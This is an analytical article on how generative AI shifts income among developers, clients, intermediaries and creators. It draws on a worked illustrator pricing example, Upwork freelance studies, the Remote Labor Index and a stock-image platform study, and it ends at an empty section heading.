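# Who captures the value when AI replaces creative work

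## Who can gain when a machine replaces paid creative work

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, translations, music and similar works on request. Companies train it on very large collections of existing work, most of it made by people such as novelists, journalists, photographers, illustrators and translators. The chatbot ChatGPT and image generators such as Midjourney reached a wide public in 2022, and clients have since been able to use AI for some of the work they used to buy from freelancers and agencies. Economists and creators have been arguing about who ends up better off.

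Creative labor is paid human work that produces creative works. Value capture refers to who ends up with the benefit a product creates, whether as income, profit, savings or use. A company can create value without capturing much of it if it builds a product that millions of people enjoy but earns almost nothing from it.

When a generated image replaces a commissioned one, several groups may gain. Developers, the companies that train AI models and sell or give access to them, gain if customers pay more than the models cost to train and run. Intermediaries are the marketplaces and agencies that connect creators with buyers and keep a share of the price, as Upwork does for freelance work and Getty Images for photographs. AI can cost an intermediary its commission, or give it something new to sell without owing any creator a fee. Clients and users gain when they pay less, wait less, or get a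 picture they would never have commissioned.

Data contributors are the people whose work developers used to train a model, with or without consent or pay. They are often the same people who lose commissions, so payment for data could in principle make up part of their loss. However, only six of the 73 data deals listed in *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (2026) mention any share of revenue for contributors. The public may gain from more plentiful books and pictures, or from taxes on developers' profits, but it can also lose. In *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, Athey and Scott Morton (2025) model a country that buys its AI from a foreign company. The company's profits leave the country, which can end up worse off overall even though AI has made production cheaper.

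### One illustration, several outcomes

Surplus is what a party gains from a trade beyond its next best option. A buyer's surplus, which economists call consumer surplus, is what the product is worth to them minus its price. A worker's surplus is their pay minus what they could earn elsewhere in the same hours. Substitution happens when a buyer uses AI output instead of work they would have paid a person to do.

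If a client pays $100 for an illustration worth $150 to them, and the illustrator could earn $60 elsewhere in the same time, the client gains $50 and the illustrator $40. Any fee between $60 and $150 would leave both better off than not trading. Where the fee falls in that range depends on how easily the client can find another illustrator and the illustrator another client.

Now an image generator can make a picture that is worth $120 to the client and costs the developer $2. The illustrator's picture is still better, but it takes $60 worth of the illustrator's time, so that trade creates $90 for the client and illustrator to share, while the AI image creates $118. The client switches, and the illustrator takes the $60 job. The split of the $118 depends on who is selling.

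If several developers offer equally good generators, each can win the sale by undercutting the others, until the price reaches $2. The client then gains $118.

If there is only one developer, the client can still hire an illustrator who would rather work for $60 than lose the commission. The client would gain $90 that way, so the developer has to leave the client at least as much and can charge at most $30. At that price, the client gains $90 and the developer gains $28.

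If illustrators have retired, retrained or never entered the trade, the client no longer has that fallback. The developer can then charge up to $120 and take the whole $118, and the client, who gained $50 before AI existed, gains nothing. Available illustrators hold the developer's price down even when nobody hires them, so the developer gains pricing power when they are gone.

| Situation | Client pays | Client gains | Illustrator gains | Developer gains | Total |
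|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | $100 to the illustrator | $50 | $40 | – | $90 |
| AI image worth $120, several developers | $2 to a developer | $118 | $0 | $0 | $118 |
| AI image worth $120, one developer, illustrators available at $60 | $30 to the developer | $90 | $0 | $28 | $118 |
| AI image worth $120, one developer, no illustrators left | $120 to the developer | $0 | $0 | $118 | $118 |
| AI image worth $60, several developers | $92 to the illustrator | $58 | $32 | $0 | $90 |

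AI adds $28 to the total gain in every row where the client switches. When developers compete, the client ends up $68 better off than before, but $40 of that is what the illustrator used to gain. A single developer takes the $28 that the technology added if illustrators are still available. If they aren't, the developer also takes the $90 that the client and the illustrator used to share.

Athey and Scott Morton derive the same kind of ceiling for a whole economy, the adoption frontier, which is the highest fees at which firms still prefer buying AI to hiring people. In their model a monopolist typically sets its fees at that ceiling. The ceiling can fall because displaced workers crowd into other jobs and push down pay there, which makes people cheaper to hire back. If displaced illustrators could earn only $40 elsewhere, the single developer's highest price would drop from $30 to $10. If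 they could earn less than $32, the client would do better with the illustrator even if the developer charged no more than its cost. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that falling wages slow automation by shrinking the saving from replacing people, though firms in its model still automate too much.

An intermediary's commission raises the maximum price the single developer can charge. If a marketplace keeps 20% of each fee, the client must pay $75 for the illustrator to receive $60, so the developer can charge $45. Developers can also charge a fixed access fee on top of a price per use. Athey and Scott Morton find that a regulator who caps only one of these charges pushes the developer to raise the other.

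If the generator is weaker, its image might be worth only $60 to the client. Several developers offer it for $2, so the client could gain $58. The illustrator can keep the commission only by cutting the fee to $92, which reduces the illustrator's gain from $40 to $32. The developers sell nothing. Under the same assumptions, an AI image worth less than $52 has no effect. Between $52 and $92, each extra dollar of value lowers the fee by a dollar, and the illustrator loses the commission only when the image is worth more than $92. So as generators improve, pay can fall for some time before anyone loses work. This possibility matters a good deal in translation, where people still correct much of what machines produce.

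Some uses of AI leave no one worse off. For example, a client who values a human illustration at $50 won't hire an illustrator who charges $60. If the client pays $2 for an AI image they value at $40, they gain $38. AI can also raise demand for some workers, such as an art director who can now complete more projects. Economists call such workers complements to the technology. In the model in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), wages fall for workers AI can replace as firms adopt it, while complementary workers gain throughout because firms need them both to use AI and to build it.

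### How much innovators have kept in the past

Whether developers will end up nearer to $0 or $118 is partly a historical question, and the usual starting point is an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus. He estimated that innovators in American business outside farming had captured about 2.2% of the total surplus from their innovations since the Second World War, according to *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Almost all the rest went to others, largely through lower prices.

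The figure is based on Nordhaus's estimates that an innovator captures about 7% of the gain in the first year, and that these extra profits then shrink by 20% a year as patents expire, competitors copy the idea, or something better arrives. At those rates, the innovator's share is about 3.6% after three years and under 1% after ten, while society continues to benefit from the innovation. In the illustration, where AI adds $28, the historical average would give the developer about 60 cents.

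The share of value that producers keep varies widely around the average. Makers of patented drugs may keep a large part of what their products are worth, while weather forecasters, whose knowledge is public, keep almost none. Investors have misjudged this share before. In Nordhaus's illustrative calculation, the rise in technology share prices between 1995 and 2000 made sense only if the new internet and computer companies could keep about 90% of the gains they created, which would have added $6 trillion to their value. The historical rate would have added about $400 billion.

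The estimate is also of little use for judging how creators fare, because it divides the gains between innovators and everybody else, a group that includes both the client who saves $98 on a picture and the illustrator who loses the commission.

AI developers could keep more than 2%. Athey and Scott Morton point to concentration at several layers of the industry. Nvidia dominates advanced chips, a few companies supply the leading models, and established firms control many of the channels through which people reach AI, such as phone operating systems and office software. A bottleneck at any one layer can raise the final price. They add that a country whose firms stop doing a kind of work may find the skill costly to rebuild, which weakens its bargaining position. In a later paper that they quote, Nordhaus described a future in which capital receives nearly all the income and labor receives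 a small though growing remainder. This is consistent with his 2% figure, which covers only innovators' profits above the normal return on investment, so workers could do badly even if innovators keep a small share.

But competitors imitate quickly, which is what eroded profits in Nordhaus's data. Chen Le (陈乐, 2026), in *硅谷最牛兄妹档还在讲着最昂贵的故事，但中国大模型已把价格打到冰点*, an article for Tencent News, reports that the price businesses actually paid per million tokens (the word fragments by which developers bill) fell from $1.15 in March 2026 to $0.68 by the autumn. The Chinese company Moonshot AI made its Kimi K3 model free for anyone to download in July, and by September Amazon was selling access to it alongside Anthropic's models. Programmers can switch to another developer's model by editing a few lines of settings, though large companies take longer because they must repeat their security checks. Some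 do switch. At the software firm Rippling, Anthropic's models handled 57% of the coding work in May and OpenAI's 16%, but OpenAI's now handle more, according to The Information's *Anthropic’s Margin is OpenAI’s Opportunity*.

These prices are for text and code, so they are only indirect evidence about pictures. Still, the market in late 2026 looks much closer to the row with several developers than to the rows with one, though that may change. A price of $2 covers the cost of running the model once but none of the cost of training it. Epoch AI's *Can AI companies become profitable?* found that OpenAI probably earned a decent margin on running its models but still made a loss after other costs, including a share of revenue owed to Microsoft. Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both plan stock market listings and need to show investors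 a sustainable business. If some developers run out of money, the remaining ones will face less competition.

### Estimating what creators lose

In the worked example the fee without AI is known, but in real markets nobody can observe what the fee would have been if AI had not arrived. Researchers therefore estimate it, most often by difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call this method "arguably the most popular quasi-experimental research design".

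Say that illustrators on a marketplace earned $1,000 a month on average in the year before image generators appeared and $850 in the year after, a fall of $150. Video editors on the same marketplace, whose work the generators could not yet do, went from $1,200 to $1,140, a fall of $60. The estimated effect of AI on the illustrators is the difference between the two changes:

(850 − 1,000) − (1,140 − 1,200) = −150 + 60 = −$90 a month.

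The $60 drop in editors' earnings is an estimate of the effect of everything else that happened in those years, such as a weak economy or a change in the marketplace's fees. It doesn't matter that editors earned more to begin with, because the method only needs parallel trends, meaning that without AI, illustrators' earnings would also have fallen by $60, to $940. The researcher must also choose whether to compare changes in dollars or in percentages. Editors lost 5%, and if illustrators would also have lost 5% without AI, they would have earned $950, and AI cost them $100.

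*The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings*, from 2025, applies the method to whole occupations. It treats occupations highly exposed to language models as affected from the end of November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and compares them with a combination of less exposed occupations that had followed a similar path before then.

The most obvious way to misjudge AI's effect on a group of workers is to overlook something else that affected them at the same time. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) measured unemployment risk in US occupations, ranked by the share of their tasks that language models could affect. Risk in the exposed occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and followed the rise in interest rates. ChatGPT appeared to have a large effect, but that effect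 almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for interest rates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* lists other factors that may track exposure to AI, including over-hiring during the pandemic, suitability for remote work, and tariffs.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, compared young workers' employment in exposed and other industries, then subtracted the same gap for older workers. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16%. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% and 18% for the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermaths, long before generative AI, so the recent fall may have other causes. However, older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier periods, and Meng and Chen do not rule out a role for AI.

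Researchers usually check whether the two groups moved together before the event. Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022) explain in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* that such tests often have too little data to detect a real divergence, and that publishing only the comparisons that pass can introduce a new bias. Anticipation can also distort the estimate. If clients in the example had already cut back on illustrators in the "before" year because they expected better generators, and this had lowered earnings by $30, the true loss would be $120 but the method would still give $90.

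AI may also affect the comparison group's earnings. Suppose displaced illustrators took up video editing, and this caused $40 of the $60 drop in the editors' earnings. Without AI, both groups would have lost only $20, so AI cost the illustrators $130 and the editors $40. The estimate counts the editors' $40 loss as unrelated to AI. Albrecht (2025), in *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression*, compares the problem to a concert. One person who stands up sees better than the person behind, but that does not mean everyone would see better if everyone stood.

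The same reasoning applies to creators who use AI themselves. Suppose ten illustrators each sell ten pictures a month at $100. If five adopt a tool that doubles their output and the extra pictures push the price down to $60, those five each earn $1,200 a month and the others $600. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of $600 for the tool's users, though they earn only $200 more than before. If all ten adopt it and the price falls to $40, clients gain but each illustrator earns $800, down from $1,000 before the tool, which no comparison between users and non-users could have revealed.

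Such errors can be large. Albrecht discusses a well-known estimate, based on comparing regions, that Chinese imports eliminated about 1.5 million US manufacturing jobs. One later model that added the links between regions implied a total loss of 2.2 million jobs, and another that allowed for changes in how many people want to work implied a gain of 1.5 million.

A last difficulty is choosing what to measure. A study that counts commissions would find no effect on the illustrator who cut the fee to $92, and a study of hourly rates might miss the one who lost the commission and dropped out of the data. Online freelance marketplaces are useful here. *AI and jobs* (2025) notes in its review of the research that they offer data on both the jobs clients post and the money workers earn.

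## Freelance writing and design marketplaces

On Upwork, one of the largest online marketplaces for freelance work, a client posts a job, freelancers apply, and the client hires someone for a fixed price or an hourly rate. Most of the jobs are short, so a client who decides to use a chatbot instead can stop posting jobs without laying anyone off. An employer with a copywriter on staff has a contract to honor, and the copywriter probably also attends meetings and answers emails, so a tool that drafts text can't replace the whole position. Upwork's public profiles also list past jobs and earnings, which lets researchers follow individual freelancers from month to month. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, written by three researchers who studied the site, gives most of these reasons for looking there for early effects of AI, and adds that official employment statistics may miss them.

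### Fewer contracts and lower earnings

*The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) uses the profiles of about 80,000 freelancers, collected in April 2023, to reconstruct their jobs and earnings for each month since January 2022. The freelancers earned an average of about $200 a month on the site. Using difference-in-differences, the study compares writers, copyeditors and proofreaders with freelancers whose work ChatGPT affected less, such as video editors and administrative assistants, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A second comparison covers designers, image editors and artists, starting in April 2022, when OpenAI released the image generator DALL-E 2. Midjourney followed in July.

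After ChatGPT's release, writers took 2% fewer jobs per month and earned 5.2% less, relative to the comparison group. For designers and artists, the declines were 2.1% and 5.2%. Both gaps were still growing when the data ended.

These percentages probably understate the loss. Most freelancers start no job in most months, so the researchers transformed jobs and earnings with a formula that resembles a logarithm but can handle zeros. With so many zeros, the result is no longer a percentage change in the total. Their separate estimates are easier to interpret. Writers' chance of starting any job in a given month fell by 1.2 percentage points, about a tenth of its previous level, and those who did find work took 4.7% fewer jobs. Together, these declines mean roughly 14% fewer jobs.

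Outcomes for writers and the comparison group had moved in parallel before ChatGPT came out. The results also held when the researchers matched freelancers with similar work histories, and when they compared each freelancer's results with the same months a year earlier to remove seasonal swings. The result for designers is less certain. The data begin in January 2022, only about three months before DALL-E 2, so there is little time to check for parallel trends. Interest rates were also rising that spring, and Frank and colleagues' work on US unemployment shows how easily researchers can mistake the effect of rising rates for the effect of AI.

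Hui and colleagues could see only profiles still active in April 2023, so their data exclude anyone who had closed their account by then. They also could not see work outside Upwork. A writer who lost jobs there may have found others elsewhere, though the researchers cite earlier research suggesting that few freelancers use several platforms at once.

### Whether skill protected freelancers

Hui and colleagues found that none of six measures of quality, including past earnings, success rate, hourly rate and Upwork's "Top Rated" badge, protected freelancers. Skilled workers have usually coped better than others when technology changed their jobs. In an earlier version of the paper, Hui and colleagues (2023) found that designers and artists with above-median past earnings lost an additional 7% of jobs and 14% of income. Such writers lost an additional 1.2% of jobs and 2.9% of income, but the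 income figure was too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The published version words the result differently, and that wording has spread. INFORMS's *Generative AI Is Upending Freelance Work* (2025), a press release from the journal's publisher, quotes Hui as saying that each 1% increase in past earnings brought an additional 1.7% drop in monthly income. That can't be right as written, because a writer who had earned twice as much as another would then lose more than their whole income. The 1.7% most likely applies to each increase in past earnings by a factor of about 2.7, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. In that case, a writer who had earned ten times as much as another lost about 4% more of their income.

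The estimates may also exaggerate how badly top freelancers did. People with low past earnings started few jobs, so their job counts had less far to drop. And if struggling freelancers were quicker to close their accounts, the low-earning group that remained would look better off than it was. There is good evidence that a strong record on Upwork did not protect writers and designers, but weaker evidence that it made things worse.

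Hui and colleagues suggest why a strong record might not help freelancers. Less experienced freelancers may have gained more from using AI themselves, which would narrow the gap in quality. Top freelancers also charged more than others and did not cut their prices much after AI arrived, so clients had more to save by replacing them.

*When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarizes a 2025 study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand fell for writing and other jobs that AI could replace, especially short ones. In jobs that complement AI, such as machine learning programming, demand rose for skilled freelancers and fell for novices. Machine learning skills became more useful as more clients wanted to use AI, whereas clients could now get text from a chatbot instead of a skilled writer.

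### The jobs that remained

Hui and colleagues counted the jobs that freelancers got, while Demirci, Hannane and Zhu, in *Who Is AI Replacing?*, counted the jobs that clients posted on a large freelancing platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators came out. The fall was larger for types of work where people searched Google more for ways to use ChatGPT, which supports the view that clients were replacing freelancers with AI.

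The remaining writing and coding jobs were more complex and paid more, but more freelancers competed for each one. Average pay can rise without anyone getting a raise. For example, if clients post five jobs at $50 and five at $150, the average is $100. If AI then replaces four of the $50 jobs, the average rises to $133, but total pay falls from $1,000 to $800. With 20 freelancers applying, the number per job rises from two to more than three.

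*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 36,000 ChatGPT conversations with job posts on Upwork. Posts for content writing kept falling between the first halves of 2023 and 2025, more than twice as fast as Upwork posts overall. The relative changes below are calculated from the paper's figures for each category's share of posts in the first half of 2026 and how that share had changed in a year.

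| Category | Share of ChatGPT conversations | Share of Upwork posts, early 2025 | Share of Upwork posts, early 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content writing | 14.5% | 1.8% | 1.3% | −31% |
| Professional and business writing | 10.2% | 0.5% | 0.4% | −20% |
| Art and illustration | 5.9% | 1.2% | 1.1% | −11% |
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 2.3% | 10.6% | 10.5% | −1% |
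| Web and mobile design | 0.2% | 5.8% | 5.2% | −12% |
| Video and animation | 1.0% | 8.6% | 10.0% | +16% |

Content writing lost almost a third of its share in a single year, more than three years after ChatGPT came out. Graphic design, a far larger category, barely changed, which is evidence against the idea that image generators have replaced designers in general. Illustration did worse than graphic design.

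Chin and colleagues found that 43 of 63 categories fit a simple pattern, losing share if people used ChatGPT heavily for that work and gaining share if they didn't. Web design is an exception, possibly because clients use specialized AI tools for it, which a sample of ChatGPT conversations would miss. The comparison can't prove that ChatGPT replaced freelancers, because it doesn't link individual clients' use of ChatGPT to the jobs they stopped posting. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both benefit if clients believe they need AI and freelancers together.

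### Selling AI skills

Some freelancers have gained from AI by selling help with it. In June 2025, Axios' *AI job substitution is real, but narrow, per new study* reported that Upwork had found freelancers' earnings from AI jobs up 25% in a year, with those doing such work earning over 40% more per hour than others. Kelly Monahan of Upwork's research institute told Axios that the gains typically went to people with experience in the field, such as graphic designers who had started using image generators.

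The hourly premium for AI work mostly disappears among similar jobs. Chin and colleagues found that posts asking for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output, had hourly rates about 9% higher than other posts, but only 1.5% higher within the same category of work and the same month. Machine learning engineers earned more than data entry clerks before generative AI and still do, so much of the 40% premium probably reflects who does AI work.

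Clients do buy more of this work at a time. Fixed-price budgets were 52% higher for AI-related posts than for others in the same category and month, and freelancers on hourly contracts worked 41% more hours in the first 90 days. A freelancer who moves into AI work can therefore expect longer projects at about the same hourly rate, which helps those who struggle to fill a week but does little for those who are already fully booked.

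Between 2023 and 2025, video production and managing social media campaigns made up a growing share of the tasks in AI-related posts, while the share for writing with AI fell, possibly because clients learned to do it themselves. Upwork's chief executive, Hayden Brown, told analysts in August 2026 that clients also hire people to repair what AI produces, for example by turning AI-generated code into a working website.

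These figures don't show how many of the freelancers who earn from AI are writers and illustrators who lost other work. Chin and colleagues cite a study by Yiu and colleagues, which found that freelancers in fields exposed to AI moved away from their old specialties and bid for more valuable contracts. The study also found that specialized skills can make such a move harder.

Freelancers who use AI to do their old jobs faster are in a more awkward position, because clients can use the same tools without hiring anyone. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026) reports interviews with 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in this position and calls it an "adoption bind". They compete for clients in richer countries, in a market with many more workers than jobs. If most of them speed up, clients may get the whole benefit, as with the ten illustrators in the earlier example. *From Producing to Validating*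 (2026) raises a longer-term concern that freelancers who mostly check AI output will lose the skills that made them worth hiring.

### How much freelance work AI can complete

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often AI can complete a whole freelance project without help. The researchers bought past work from freelancers, along with the client's instructions and files. The set has 240 projects in fields such as product design, architecture, video and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent, a system that can use a computer and work through many steps alone, receives the same instructions and files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's, and it passes if most of them judge that a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

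In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. Those projects were cheaper than average, accounting for $1,720 of the $143,991 that all the projects had cost. Nearly half of the work agents submitted was of poor quality, and more than a third was incomplete. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, writing and collecting data from websites.

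Scores have risen quickly since then. In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%, according to *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元. Part of the improvement came from a second agent, which played a demanding client and sent the work back for corrections. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3%, while the other models in the comparison scored between 18% and 21%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

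A client can use the pass rate to decide whether to try AI before hiring a freelancer. If a freelancer would charge $200 and the client hires one whenever AI fails, trying AI first saves money on average only if the attempt costs less than the pass rate times $200. That limit was $5 at the October 2025 rate, $32 in July 2026 and $83 in November, before counting the time needed to check the work. In the July test, Claude Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project. Spending all of it on a typical project would have lost money on average, though a client who could guess which projects AI would pass would do better.

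Mazeika and colleagues' own measure of savings, autoflation, is more favorable to AI. It adds up the cost of the cheapest successful way to complete each project, whether by AI or by a person, and compares the total with what the freelancers charged. It leaves out the cost of failed attempts, so it measures what a client would save if they knew in advance which projects AI could complete.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or being part of a team, and covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, instead tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

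Freelancers lost work despite AI's low score on the index. Clients were already posting far fewer writing jobs in 2023, two years before the best agent could complete one in forty of the index's projects. One reason is that clients may accept work that is worse but much cheaper, as in the worked example. They can also ask a chatbot for a draft and edit it themselves, whereas the index tests only what AI can finish alone. The index also contains relatively little writing, where the losses came first.

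### Where the money went

Hui and colleagues concluded that employers were better placed than workers to capture the value of AI, at least in the short run. The difference in price makes this plausible. ChatGPT was free at its release, and a standard subscription costs $20 a month, or $240 a year, while Upwork's clients spend an average of $5,418 a year. Businesses that pay by the token, a word or fragment of a word, can get text for even less. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $40 per million output tokens, so a 1,000-word article costs about five cents, plus the cost of any tokens the model uses to think before writing.

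No study here measures what clients saved. When a post for a $200 article disappears, the client may have used a chatbot and saved nearly $200, minus the value of the time spent on prompting and corrections. They may also have written the article themselves, hired someone elsewhere or dropped the idea, perhaps because business was bad. Hui and colleagues had no data on job posts or on which clients used AI, so they could not tell these cases apart. The $20 subscription also can't be treated as the cost of replacing one contract, because it covers everything else the client asks the chatbot.

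Freelancers on Upwork lost more income than the company did between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, both in dollars and as a percentage. Client spending on the site fell 3.6% to $966 million, and Upwork's revenue fell 2% to $192 million, according to PYMNTS's *Upwork Navigates Cross-Currents as AI Reshapes Freelance Demand*, a trade-press report. The rest of the spending, most of it freelancers' pay, fell by about 4%, or $32 million.

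Growth in AI-related work offset only part of the decline. Clients were spending about $330 million a year on it, up 22%, so they spent roughly $15 million more that quarter than a year before. They spent about $51 million less on everything else. Besides AI, Upwork blamed a weak labor market and changes to Google's search engine that sent it fewer new clients. But the company had previously identified about 10% of its volume as most exposed to automation, and Brown said this part was shrinking faster than expected.

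Upwork's revenue fell 8% in the third quarter of 2026, to $186 million (Upwork, 2026), from a record $201.7 million a year earlier (Upwork, 2025). Its adjusted EBITDA, a measure of operating profit before interest, taxes and some other costs, still rose from $59.6 million to $63.8 million. Chief financial officer Erica Gessert credited cost cutting, new ways of charging customers and a subscription plan for larger clients. Upwork also said that clients had spent $112 million on freelancers with AI skills, 55% more than a year earlier. That is a big jump from the second quarter's pace, but the two quarters' figures may not count the same work.

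Hui and colleagues estimated that Upwork could lose about $34 million a year, or about 5% of its 2023 revenue of $689 million, if every occupation on the site declined as much as writing had. Upwork still expected at least $730 million in revenue for 2026 when it cut its forecast in August, so any loss from AI has reduced its growth since 2023.

Upwork now also relies on AI developers to find clients. Since August 2026, people have been able to search for freelancers and draft job posts inside assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Spending on work that began this way more than doubled between September and October, though Upwork gave no dollar amount. If many clients start to arrive through an assistant, its developer will be an intermediary between them and Upwork, as Upwork is between clients and freelancers, and could ask for a share of the price.

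## Stock images: one marketplace and the agency Getty Images

Stock images are ready-made photographs and illustrations that customers license from an agency's website. Someone writing about fuel prices, for example, can search for a picture of a woman filling up a car and use it within minutes. Nobody commissions these pictures, so the photographer pays for travel, models and equipment in advance, uploads the pictures, and earns a royalty if customers use them.

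Buyers of stock images can use AI to generate a picture instead of licensing one, much as Upwork's clients can generate text. Sellers can also use AI to generate pictures and upload them by the thousand. The agency takes its share of the price whether or not AI made the picture, so it could gain from AI even while photographers lose.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies one of the largest stock image platforms, which it does not name. The platform offers almost 500 million images and videos. Customers pay a monthly subscription that covers a set number of images, and every image costs the same. The contributor receives 33% of the price of each image a customer uses. On a $30 plan with ten images, each image costs $3, of which the contributor gets about $1 and the platform about $2. Getty Images, its cheaper brand iStock, and Adobe Stock also charge a single price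 for most images.

With a single price, sellers can't cut their fees in response to AI, as the illustrator in the earlier example did (from $100 to $92). Extra competition lowers the chance that any one picture sells. Even before AI images arrived, only about a quarter of new pictures in ordinary categories sold at all.

### A platform admits AI images

In December 2022 the platform announced that contributors could sell AI images if they labeled them, and the rule took effect six months later. It barred AI from pictures that feature real brands or serve as news images, mainly because of copyright. The labels are probably reliable. People and software both screen uploads, and a contributor caught lying loses their account and all their images. Contributors also have little to gain from lying, since labeled and unlabeled images sell for the same price.

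Goldberg and Lam treated each search term as a small market. They collected about 3.3 million images from 62,000 contributors under 1,841 search terms, 395 of them brands such as Starbucks or Chanel. AI images could enter the market for "tennis ball" but not for "Starbucks", so they used the brand-name markets as the comparison group in a difference-in-differences estimate. Before the announcement, new images, active sellers and sales had moved in parallel in the two groups, although brand-name images were far more likely to sell.

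Goldberg and Lam report in their introduction that admitting AI images raised the number of active sellers by 88%, new images by 78% and sales by 39%, while the number of active sellers working without AI fell by about 23%. The figures for images and sales are coefficients on a logarithmic scale, so they understate the increases, which are about 119% for images, a figure that also appears later in the paper, and 48% for sales. Goldberg and Lam have since revised their estimates, and the new abstract appeared in the Ryan Institute on Complexity's *AI & Innovation Speaker Series* (2026). The table compares the two versions, with the 2025 figures converted to ordinary percentages.

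| Effect of admitting AI images | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Active sellers | +89% | +47% |
| New images | +119% | +136% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| Active sellers working without AI | −22% | −29% |
| New images made without AI | −20% | −15% |
| Sales of images made without AI | −32% | −28% |

In both versions, sales of images made without AI fell by about 30%. The growth in total sales is much less certain. The data show whether an image had ever sold but not when, so Goldberg and Lam assumed any sale happened in the month the image appeared. When they instead spread the sales over later months, based on a smaller sample they had checked twice, total sales rose by only about 13%, while sales of images made without AI still fell by 34%.

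The two versions also differ on average sales per seller. If sales rose 48% and the number of sellers rose 89%, the average fell by about a fifth. The 2026 estimates imply that it rose by about a quarter. Both averages combine people who took pictures with newcomers who generated them, so neither describes a typical photographer.

The number of sellers working without AI includes anyone who uploaded at least one image made without AI in a given month. A photographer who switched entirely to AI, or who kept old pictures on sale but stopped adding new ones, would drop out of that count without leaving the platform.

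Sellers began to cut back before the new rule took effect. In the six months after the announcement, new images fell by about 11% and active sellers by about 14%, relative to the brand-name markets. Goldberg and Lam attribute this to photographers who stopped uploading once they knew that AI images were coming. But image generators had just become widely available, and customers could more safely generate a picture of a tennis ball than one of a Starbucks shop. The estimates therefore can't fully separate the effect of the platform's decision from that of these tools. Goldberg and Lam doubt that many of the platform's customers switched to making their own pictures, because they pay for reliable sourcing and clear copyright. The rise in total sales supports their view, at least for a period that ended in 2024.

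AI may also have affected the comparison group. If photographers switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing Starbucks shops, uploads would rise in the brand-name markets, and the estimate would exaggerate the loss in the affected markets. Such moves are less likely into brand-name markets whose pictures look least like those in the affected markets, so Goldberg and Lam repeated the analysis with more weight on those brand-name markets. The results were largely similar.

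### Quality, variety and niche markets

To measure quality, Goldberg and Lam trained a model on images from before the change to predict which ones would sell. Given one image that had sold and one that hadn't, the model would rank the sold image higher about 72% of the time. Quality here therefore means how closely an image resembles pictures that buyers used to choose. By this measure, new images improved by less than 1% in the 2025 results and by 10% in the 2026 version. Images made without AI also improved by about 2% in that version, probably because weaker sellers had left.

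Waikar (2025), in *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose*, quotes Goldberg describing this as what people hope competition will do: "The good ones stay and the bad ones leave." Goldberg and Lam also measured the concentration of sales with an index that sums the squares of sellers' percentage shares, so ten equal sellers would score 1,000 and a single seller 10,000. Among images made without AI, the index rose by about 540 points, against an average of 1,400, which suggests that some of the sellers who left had a sizable share of sales.

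The non-AI images on offer improved, but the quality of the ones buyers bought did not change detectably. Goldberg and Lam suggest that the flood of AI images made good photographs harder to find.

The researchers measured variety by converting each image into a list of numbers that represents its content, then checking how far new images were from older ones. In the 2025 version, AI images added variety, while the remaining photographs and illustrations became slightly less varied. According to the more cautious 2026 abstract, AI images cluster within a narrow range, which may limit their value to buyers. For example, a search for "road rage" might now return hundreds more similar pictures of an angry driver. The abstract also reports that people working without AI have moved into niches.

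The effects also differed between markets. Small markets are those with no more than 374 images before the change. Markets for pictures of people matter because the platform requires signed consent (a release) from anyone whose likeness appears. The percentages are converted from the 2025 results.

| Type of market | New images | New images made without AI | Sales | Sales of images made without AI |
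|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | +163% | −13% | +63% | −23% |
| Large | +85% | −25% | +35% | −38% |
| Mostly people | +145% | −17% | +59% | −32% |
| Mostly other subjects | +87% | −23% | +33% | −31% |

In small markets, AI supplied pictures that few photographers had thought worth the cost of taking. According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, these niches are "particularly at risk" of losing human work. The estimates only partly support this. Sales of images made without AI fell less in small markets than in large ones, but the share of those images that sold at all fell by about 7 percentage points in small markets and 4 in large ones.

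Releases may protect photographers, since a generated face can resemble a real person who never agreed to appear. Goldberg and Lam think they do, because fewer sellers working without AI left the markets for pictures of people. Consent rules may have kept more of these photographers uploading, but their sales fell by about as much as elsewhere, and the share of their new images that sold fell by more.

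### Who gained on the platform

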